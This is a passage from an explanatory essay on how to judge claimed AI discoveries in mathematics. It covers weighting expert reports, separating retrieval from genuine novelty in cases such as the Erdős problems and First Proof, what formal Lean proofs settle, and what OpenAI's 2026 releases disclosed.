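That result is much more informative than a collection of success stories, but reporting that "at least one of four" systems passed is a small version of the 200-expert problem. If only one system passed on each of the seven problems, there would be 7 passes in 40 attempts, an average of about 18% per system. If all four passed on all seven, the average would be 70%. To judge a single system, a reader needs that system's own total.

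### When the expert may be wrong

The calculations so far assume that the expert never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose that the single expert in the announced trial accepts every correct answer but also, by mistake, 5% of failed ones. She would then report a success with these probabilities:

strong model: 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.335

weak model: 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0595

If the expert accepts even 5% of wrong answers as correct, the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to about 5.6, and the belief rises only to 58%. A weak model gives so many wrong answers that about five in six of the answers the expert accepts from it would be wrong.

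If a second expert separately checks the answer and also misses 5% of errors, the ratio rises to about 24. A formal proof brings it back to almost 30, if the formal statement matches what the expert meant.

### Choosing which experts to trust

Most readers can't check a research proof, so they have to judge the expert instead. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that trust in experts is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagrees. He imagines a novice choosing between two experts with opposing views, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other people's appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

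Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many truths in a field and can use them to answer new questions in it, so expertise is limited to a field. Isaac Rajagopal was probably one of the best people in the world to check ChatGPT's proof about sums of whole numbers, because the model had built on his method. But checking that proof didn't make him an expert on how often the model succeeds in geometry or medicine. A mathematician's report therefore deserves more weight on whether the model did something once than on whether it does it reliably.

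Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% were unfavourable, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. People who write about AI can have similar interests. According to Quanta Magazine, Ernest Ryu took leave from UCLA to work at OpenAI a few months after sharing the proof he had found with ChatGPT's help. That doesn't show that his account was biased, and anyone with the training can check the proof. Interests matter more for claims that are hard to check, such as how much time the model saved or what it will do next year. Critics can have interests too, such as a reputation for scepticism.

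Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, though it isn't obvious how a novice could check one. He answers that some statements only experts can judge today will later be easy for anyone to judge. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see.

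Forecasts about AI can be checked much sooner. Ryu predicted that within a year, after two or three more model releases, AI would be assisting really substantial discoveries. The solutions to ten open problems that OpenAI published in August 2026 suggest that he was right, despite any interest he may have had. But one vague forecast isn't much of a track record. An expert who had correctly predicted which problems a model would solve would have earned more trust because, as Goldman notes, it is hard to be right by luck when a question has a great many possible answers.

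A novice can also learn something from an argument between two experts without understanding all of it. If one answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this is a delicate test, because a practised speaker can seem better informed than they are.

### Reports that share a source

Ten experts who agree may provide no more evidence than one if they all rely on the same person. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice knows the guru's opinion, the followers' opinions add no evidence.

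Suppose expert X accepts a claim, and then expert Y accepts it too. By Goldman's argument, Y's agreement is further evidence only if

P(Y accepts | X accepts and the claim is true) > P(Y accepts | X accepts and the claim is false)

So Y must be at least somewhat better than chance at noticing when X is wrong. Y can do this by working separately or by looking for flaws in X's argument. In the earlier example, a second expert who checked the answer raised the likelihood ratio from 5.6 to 24. If she had trusted her colleague without checking, it would have stayed at 5.6, and a hundred people sharing the result online wouldn't have changed it either.

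Gowers relied on Rajagopal to check the later proofs described in his post about ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because reading them properly would have meant studying Rajagopal's paper first. The two mathematicians therefore count as one check on those proofs, and news stories based on the post add no further checks.

People can also share a source of error without reading one another. If a company gives early access to 50 people who liked its last model, their reports will probably err in the same direction even if they never discuss the new one.

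In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady gives a qualified defence of favouring the view that more experts hold. Numbers might help partly because people don't choose whom to follow at random. If many mathematicians who know Rajagopal's work are willing to rely on him, that is some evidence that he is reliable, even if none of them has read the proof. But it is evidence about Rajagopal, and the thousandth person to trust him adds very little to it.

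Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people reasonably copy earlier people's judgements instead of relying on their own information. A large consensus can then rest on a few early judgements. Opinions of a new model may form this way in the days after its release, when most people have read about it more than they have used it.

### Reported failures

A single failure is usually weaker evidence than a single success. In the example, one failure in an announced trial lowers the belief that the model is strong only from 20% to 15%, because even a strong model fails 70% of the time. If poor prompting cut a strong model's success rate to 5%, a failure would lower the belief by less than one percentage point.

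*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that skilled users of AI had higher failure rates than unskilled ones. The skilled users worked with the model more actively, which made its failures easier to see, and they were more likely to recover from them. They also succeeded at harder problems. Less skilled users tended to accept the model's answers, so someone who reports no failures may just not have noticed any.

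Reports of failure also go out of date, sometimes within days. In early March 2026, days after Claude Opus 4.6 got stuck on the even case of Knuth's puzzle, Filip Stappers suggested that Claude use a free optimisation tool from Google. Claude then began to find solutions for particular values within seconds, but no general method. By 4 March, Ho Boon Suan had used GPT-5.3-codex to write a program that worked for every even m from 8 to 200. GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof that the program's method works for every even m from 8 upwards.

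Academic studies take much longer. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Of the 2026 publications whose newest evaluated model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor. Faster peer review would help only a little, because about 81% of the journal articles published after a successor's release had also been submitted after it.

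More rigorous studies can be even more out of date. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. A doctor may therefore have to choose between a careful trial of an old model and a quick study of a recent one.

Readers can easily miss this. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts of such studies describe the results as if they applied to AI in general. Of the full papers they checked that tested reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21% disclosed whether that feature was on. But they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A newer model might fail at the same task, and someone has to rerun the test to find out.

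An old success is usually a better guide to current models than an old failure. Newer models can generally do what older ones could, and they may also succeed where older ones failed. A success from 2025 is therefore a rough minimum for what models can do now.

Reporting bias affects failures too. Ioannidis observes that in fashionable fields, negative results may become attractive to publish only after another team has claimed a positive one. The published record then alternates between extreme claims and extreme refutations. After a company announces a striking success, a sceptic may try many prompts and publish the silliest answer. Readers need to know how many problems the company tried and how many prompts the sceptic tried.

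### When a report and a score disagree

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yet that October, ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs for his optimisation problem. Current models are much better, but these results still show how to deal with a conflict between a benchmark score and an expert's experience.

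The score and the report may be about different models. Quanta Magazine doesn't specify which version of ChatGPT Ryu used, and that version may have been weaker than the models that did well at the Olympiad.

Even if the model was the same, the tasks were very different. Olympiad problems are hard puzzles with known answers, while nobody had solved Ryu's problem in 42 years. A model could easily do well at one and badly at the other. The score is also imprecise, because five correct answers out of six are compatible with a true success rate from about 36% to nearly 100%. Ryu tried only one problem, but he was well qualified to recognise a wrong proof, and he judged the model by reading its arguments, not by its Olympiad score.

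Bayes' rule can combine the two:

odds after both = odds before × ratio for the score × ratio for the report, given the score

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives a 20% probability to the claim that the model can usually prove research results in Ryu's field at the first attempt. The reader thinks the Olympiad score is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The score therefore raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. Suppose also that the model would fail on 40% of such problems if the claim is true and on 95% if it is false. The first wrong proof Ryu reports then multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.95, which lowers the probability to about 17%. The reader shouldn't multiply by that ratio again for each further wrong proof, because they all concern one problem, which may have been too hard for the model.

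The score and the report don't conflict on a different claim, that the model can help an expert find a new proof. Ryu eventually got his proof with ChatGPT's help, so this has happened at least once. We don't know how often the model would help, because other mathematicians may have spent the same week on their own open problems and got nowhere.

How much weight to give each kind of evidence therefore depends on the intended use. Someone who wants a model to check lecture notes on known results can give the Olympiad score more weight, while someone who wants help with an open problem should give more to Ryu's report. If the decision is important, it would be better to test the current model on ten problems of the relevant kind and count the failures.

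## How to tell whether an AI result is new

Checking that a result is correct doesn't show whether someone had already found it. Many novelty claims begin when a model's answer surprises an expert. But the surprise only shows that the expert hadn't seen the idea before, and a language model is trained on far more text than any expert has read.

An old result may also go by another name. In August 2025 the mathematician Nikita Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 a theorem that he and four colleagues had just proved and asked for similar results. The theorem was about choosing a few points from a set so that, for every point in the set, some chosen point is at least 1/32 as large in each coordinate. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the model pointed to a paper from 2000 about optimisation with several goals, where such a selection is called an approximate Pareto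 set. The paper looked unrelated until the mathematicians worked through its proof. An expert who first saw that older idea in a model's answer could easily have mistaken it for a new idea from the model.

Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers, and five contain a new idea. All five surprise an expert, but so do 20 of the other 95, because nobody can read everything. Then 20 of the 25 surprising answers, or four in five, contain only old ideas.

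An expert's surprise is better evidence that a result is new if the expert knows what people have already tried on that problem. Isaac Rajagopal was therefore well placed to judge ChatGPT's proof about sums of whole numbers, though even he could compare it only with methods he knew.

### Four degrees of novelty

A correct answer can be new to different degrees:

- **Retrieval:** the model finds or remembers an existing solution.
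- **Adaptation:** it changes a known method to fit a similar problem.
- **Recombination:** it joins known ideas that nobody had joined for this purpose.
- **New idea:** it introduces a method or concept that the earlier literature doesn't contain, even in pieces.

A result can be new without containing a new idea. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. Tao said the result was new to the best of his knowledge, but noted that people had proved similar results by similar methods. The result was therefore an adaptation of earlier work. In another case, a model's solution to Erdős problem 281 turned out to differ from one already in the literature, so the argument may have been new even though the result wasn't.

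It is hard to say how new a result is because nearly every proof uses known tools, and a sceptic can describe almost any new idea as a recombination of old ones. It helps to ask how much a specialist who knew the earlier work would still have had to discover to get the result.

### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

The best-known confusion between retrieval and discovery began with a website run by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester. The site lists problems posed by Erdős and marks each as open or solved. In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT a problem marked open, and it returned a reference to a solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had joined OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial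 solutions to another 11.

According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke's October announcement described the ten problems as "listed as open". That was accurate, but Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder pointed out that "found solutions" can mean either finding them in a library or working them out. The words "previously unsolved" wrongly implied that GPT-5 had worked them out, when it had found existing solutions.

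Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* He explained that GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologised.

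In November, Sawhney and Sellke's careful account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* listed published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten others, one fewer than the announcement had claimed. They also described a new idea from GPT-5 that, combined with suggestions people had already posted online, helped settle another problem, number 848.

The retrieval was impressive. One problem came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt from a screenshot of Bloom's page. For another, the model had to recognise that a 1984 paper answered the question by proving something more general. Such papers are easy to miss. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on an Erdős problem and recommended it to others before finding that a 1976 paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős" had solved it.

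### The Gemini study of 700 open problems

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team gave Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's list. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how few of the answers passed each check.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
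| Answers its own checker considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Solutions that seemed new | 4 |

Fifty of the technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Sometimes this was because of a slip on Bloom's page or in Erdős's paper, but more often the model's answer used the wrong meaning of a technical term.

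The literature already contained solutions to nine of the 13 remaining problems. Aletheia had found five of these solutions. It appeared to have solved the other four problems independently, and people found the earlier solutions afterwards. The team read the model's reasoning and saw no sign of copying, but couldn't rule out that it had absorbed the solutions in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

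The four seemingly new solutions were modest. Two answered only part of a problem, and a third followed immediately from published results. The team thought none of the four deserved a research paper on its own, though the solution to problem 1051 led to one after people and AI generalised it.

The count of new solutions had fallen from nine to five when the study first appeared in January, and it fell to four in the February revision. The reductions came from earlier solutions or from problems with different intended meanings, not from mathematical mistakes. The team found these issues harder to check than the proofs. Four is still an upper limit, because someone may find an older solution.

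Dividing 13 or four by 700 doesn't give a success rate for solving open problems, because many of the problems weren't really open, some had faulty statements, and nobody read most of the 488 answers that Aletheia's checker rejected. The figures are also out of date. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that a newer agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

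The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* summarises two reasons Tao gives for caution about the word "open". First, Erdős problems differ enormously in difficulty, and hardly anyone has seriously tried many of the easier ones, so a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because it was neglected. Second, people have several times credited AI with solving a problem and later found the solution in an old paper.

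Problem 333 is an example. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first time a language model working on its own had solved an Erdős problem that no person had solved. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in a 1977 paper. DeepMind's Aletheia had already identified the earlier result, but DeepMind hadn't yet published its findings.

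Feng and colleagues write that human mathematicians rarely repeat published results like this by accident. They think AI does because many of the solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid much attention if a person had found them. For instance, a 1981 paper answered Problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors seemed unaware that they were solving one of Erdős's problems. Literature searches are therefore probably least reliable for the easy, obscure problems that models solve most often.

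### Research proposals and unpublished biology

Experts in other fields have also mistaken old ideas for new ones. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford found that researchers in language processing rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. Those reviewers judged the ideas as they would judge honest proposals. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents.

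The experts found that 24% of the documents either matched the method of an existing paper step by step or borrowed heavily from one, without giving credit. The earlier papers' authors confirmed the overlap. Automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching this because a model can copy an idea in different words. The models are now old, so the 24% may not apply to current ones, but the study shows how much an expert's judgement can depend on whether they look for a source.

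One dispute over an AI result in biology concerned whether it only recombined existing ideas. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His team had concluded, but not yet published, that these pieces take tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different bacteria. In early 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, ranked the same explanation first after two days. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google told him it didn't.

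New Scientist then reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team, which described how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The remaining step was to infer that different tails could explain how the DNA spreads between species. Penadés told the magazine that all the parts were already public but scattered, and that the system had put them together. Doing so was useful, but it was a much smaller step than the first news stories implied. Comparing the system's two days with the team's several years is also misleading, because the team had spent much of that time on experiments to show that the hypothesis was true.

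In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, an immunologist reports that GPT-5 Pro correctly predicted the result of an unpublished experiment, in which briefly treating engineered immune cells with a sugar-like compound made them better at killing lymphoma cells. But the model had first been given unpublished data on how the compound affected related cells, and a guess about whether killing would rise or fall could easily be right by luck. The account is better evidence that the model can interpret data than that it had a new idea.

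### Ways to check for novelty

The obvious check is to search the literature, which AI has made much easier, but finding nothing doesn't prove that a result is new. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes a collection of open research problems whose builders used AI agents to check that each was still open. They still had to remove a problem from an earlier version after a second review found that the literature already contained the answer.

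A formal proof can't show whether a result is new because, as Jiang and colleagues stress, a checked proof may add nothing new to mathematics. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in Lean, solved Erdős problem 397, but the problem turned out to be nearly the same as one from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts.

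Another approach is to test a model on problems whose solutions have never been public. This mostly prevents the contamination that affects ordinary benchmarks, but the model's training data may still include a closely related solution. Unpublished work can also reach an AI company through the tools researchers use. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, amid questions about unpublished work by outside mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a wider worry about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

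Researchers could also train a model only on material from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself, since it could not have found the answer in its training data. Hassabis has suggested trying this with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, by training a model only on what people knew in 1911.

There may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a strong model, and a single later document in the training data could reveal the answer. The testers also know the answer, so their question may contain a large hint. For example, asking a model how gravity could be a property of space and time already gives it much of Einstein's idea. Recent discoveries are easier to use, because a model with an earlier training cutoff can't have read about them. *OpenFrontiers* keeps a separate set of solved problems for testing rediscovery, including four that were on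 its open list until 2026. Testers have to keep the model off the web, and even then, part of the solution may have been circulating before the cutoff.

### First Proof's second batch

The most careful use of unpublished problems so far is First Proof, a project whose second batch of ten problems Tao described in his essay. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each problem came from the contributor's own research and had a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors also recorded in advance what was new about their proof and how hard it had been to find.

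Contributors weren't allowed to discuss their problems with AI, except through services that keep no data. The organisers used such services to try each candidate problem on several leading models, and none solved any of the final ten. They dropped two other candidates because AI found published results from which the answers followed quickly. Even the specialists who had chosen the problems for their novelty had missed those results.

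The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three coordinate calls to publicly available models: ProofCouncil (from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Princeton's Momus. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. ProofCouncil gave no answer to one problem because of technical trouble, so there were 39 answers to grade.

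Thirty specialists refereed the answers, three for each problem. Two or three of them read each answer without knowing which system had written it. They could judge it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, and the best answers to two others needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last, a geometry problem from Larry Guth of MIT. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026), while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on four of the nine that both systems answered. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten answers, compared with $3,186 for ProofCouncil's nine.

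How long people took to solve a problem was a poor guide to what the systems could do. Guth spent about two weeks on his result, at a third of his working time. Three mathematicians spent four to five weeks on a problem about random processes, yet one system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees.

An answer could pass without being original. Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had already solved in a published paper. He thought a good graduate student who knew that paper could solve the variant fairly quickly, and wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Some answers followed the proof almost line by line and kept his labels, and two never cited his paper. The referees passed the answers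 because the rules put correctness first, but a journal would probably have rejected them for plagiarism. One answer did contain a construction with six triangles that surprised the referees.

The systems also found some arguments of their own. One problem involved weights that add up to 1, each counted independently with probability p. The task was to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the counted total is at least p with probability at least p. Two mathematicians had proved that this holds for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by linking it to a conjecture from the 1980s. ProofCouncil did not find that link, but it proved the inequality for p = 1/k with any positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees thought the result for p = 2/k was new.

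First Proof can therefore show whether a model finds a new argument for a result that one group already knows. It doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or invent a useful concept, and the organisers admit they don't know how to measure that.

A third batch followed in October 2026, with ten new problems and similar rules. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine right, GPT-6 Astra got seven, and the other three systems got four, three and none. The improvement since June can't be measured precisely, because the problems were different and three of the systems, including the top two, could search the web. But it is now clear that the best systems can solve most problems of this kind.

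### Results that experts accept as new

Specialists have accepted some AI results as new in a stronger sense. In spring 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in advanced mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that people who had worked on the problem usually began by restating it in terms of probability, but the model didn't. Their surprise is fairly good evidence that the approach was new, because they knew what people had tried. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who has criticised the hype about AI in mathematics, called the result "reasonably interesting", unlike earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

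The clearest case is the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. Let u(n) be the largest number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. With four points the answer is five, which two equilateral triangles with a shared side achieve. Erdős conjectured that u(n) grows only slightly faster than n. More exactly, for every ε > 0,

u(n) ≤ n^(1+ε)

once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs.

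An earlier counterexample is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The problem was famous, and most mathematicians believed the conjecture was true, so a disproof would have drawn wide attention. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with AI in November 2026. But *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) points out that most of mathematics isn't like these famous problems, and that judging a result's significance usually takes experts.

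Nine mathematicians examined the unit distance proof in a paper that accompanied the announcement. Gowers wrote in the paper that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that." Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the proof really impressive. He announced in July that he was leaving for a job at OpenAI, but the case for the result's novelty doesn't depend on his opinion.

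Other mathematicians' follow-up work is better evidence than praise. Within weeks, people had substantially improved the result. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, also used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about the sums and products of real numbers. If the method had been a routine adaptation, specialists would probably have used it on these problems already.

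On the scale above, the unit distance proof is probably a recombination. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. This makes the proof weaker evidence that a model can build a new theory, but not a minor achievement, since many admired human proofs also connect distant fields.

Bloom, who had firmly corrected OpenAI ten months earlier, called the company's August results on ten open problems "big news" and ranked them above the unit distance result (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

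## Whether outsiders can verify a claimed AI discovery

Specialists can agree that an AI result is correct and new without knowing how the model got it. The proof may be public, but usually only the company that ran the model has the records of how it was found. The same proof is much better evidence of a model's ability if it took one prompt and three hours of computing than if it took a thousand attempts and a mathematician's corrections, and readers may not be able to tell from the proof which happened.

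### What a formal proof settles

A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the earlier steps and the axioms. Tao points out that once the kernel accepts a proof, its correctness no longer depends on the author's reputation or diligence. This is very useful when the author is a language model or a company selling a product.

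But the kernel only checks the proof against the statement in the file, and a dishonest submitter could change what that statement means. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. If a file redefined "prime" to mean "odd number", Lean would accept a very short proof of the conjecture.

Adamczewski and Bloom prevent this with Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. It accepts a submission only if its statement and every definition the statement depends on exactly match a trusted copy. It also rejects any axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and it runs the whole proof through the kernel again in case the submission switched off some of the checks.

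Someone still has to write the trusted copy, and it may not match the original question. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind agent solved nine of 353 formal statements drawn from open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that some of the 353 covered only part of a problem or a variant of it. The nine solved statements came from seven problems and unambiguously settled only four. In problem 741, the answer depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The agent disproved the conjecture for one meaning and proved it for another, and the conjecture remains open for a third.

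A short formal statement is easier to compare with the original problem. One of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 is 199 pages long and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in a certain strip have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved the weaker statement that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes only nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for trickery. A mathematician who knows Lean can read those nine lines and rely on the computer to check the proof, instead of reading all 199 pages. But as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release as a whole matched the original problems.

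Even when it proves the right statement, a formal proof doesn't show who had the key idea or whether the result matters. Lean can certify the product of two long numbers as firmly as a theorem people have wanted for a century. After a proof is checked, Tao says, someone has to explain it clearly, other mathematicians have to absorb it into their own work, and the most important results eventually reach the textbooks. He expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can do any of this.

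According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met that October. They recommended that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice and that experts in each subject guide the libraries of formal definitions and theorems.

### What announcements leave out

Tao writes the general claim about AI and mathematics as a sentence with blanks. Some tools can do some research tasks, at some expense, with some human supervision and some rate of success. The announcement of a solved problem often leaves most of these blanks empty. Adamczewski and Bloom, whose benchmark Epoch AI runs, arranged the missing information Tao describes into four points and added a fifth:

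1. Failures: how many problems the model tried and didn't solve.
2. Costs: how many attempts it made and how much computing they used.
3. Human help: how far mathematicians guided the model.
4. Overlap with earlier work: how much of the solution was already in the literature.
5. Comparison across models: whether other models could solve the same problems under the same conditions.

OpenAI's August 2026 release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, makes its proofs public and introduces "a selection of ten results", but it doesn't give the number of failures.

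The cost was also unclear. Willison took it to be under $2,000 for each result. But thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as putting the total for finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, which seems more like a figure for all ten. Either way, the figure covers only the tokens needed to find solutions, so it probably excludes spending on problems the model failed to solve.

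### OpenAI's October release

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had only started training the model on 28 August. It gave no details about most of the results, so mathematicians had almost nothing to check.

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Gowers, are unpaid, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and got more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September.

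A week later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 groups represent a success rate of about 9%. Only 63% of the groups contain full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Leech and colleagues call the result "insanely impressive" but note that the rate is far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Without the number of attempts, readers could easily have assumed that the model solved most of the problems it tried.

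The share of results with formal proofs also depends on whether one counts manuscripts or groups. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, reports that OpenAI had formalized 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. The 719 are presumably the original 722 minus three that OpenAI withdrew. Dividing 300 by the 372 groups gives 81%, but that figure would be misleading if some groups contain several of the formalized results.

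Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated the argument in one of the three. The other two failed because they relied on a construction from that paper. A mathematician could have checked every line of those two without finding the mistake, since it was in the first.

Other results in the release carry a similar risk. One of the most important is a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other papers in the release, which outsiders hadn't confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. A complete formal proof removes this risk because it has to include everything the result depends on.

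AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks for much more than correct proofs. The table compares its main requests with what OpenAI released.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | An unnamed internal model, which had also produced the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Prompts | For ten results |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | For ten results |
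| Time and estimated cost | Estimates in ChatGPT Pro usage, averaging about three hours per result |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | 300 out of 719 manuscripts |
| Number of similar problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted in all |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, which keeps earlier versions |
| No more testing of advanced problems on private models | Declined |

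This is much more than OpenAI disclosed in August, and the number of attempts is probably the most useful part. The amount of human help is harder to judge. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If so, people contributed little beyond choosing the problem and wording the prompt. For most results, though, the company's statement is the only evidence outsiders have of this.

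Constantin also reports that two results didn't follow the standard procedure. One is the zeta function result, which the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich thought would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. A person edited its write-up for readability, and Leech and colleagues suspect that the result took far more than three hours of computing. The average cost is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the most celebrated result.

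Researchers could best check how the model works by running it on the same prompts, but TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they have no access to it. AGMAI warned that private models could create a two-tier system in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* replies that testing internal models helps the company develop better tools for scientists, and that the company is working to release this model responsibly.

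Access would be most useful if it came soon, because the published proofs may end up in the training data of later models.

### The credit dispute over Navier–Stokes

The same internal model had already been at the centre of a dispute over the source of a proof's main idea. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and there is a $1 million prize for settling whether a smooth flow can ever "blow up", reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. TechSpot puts the computing cost at millions of dollars. A computer has checked the proof, and its correctness isn't part of the dispute.

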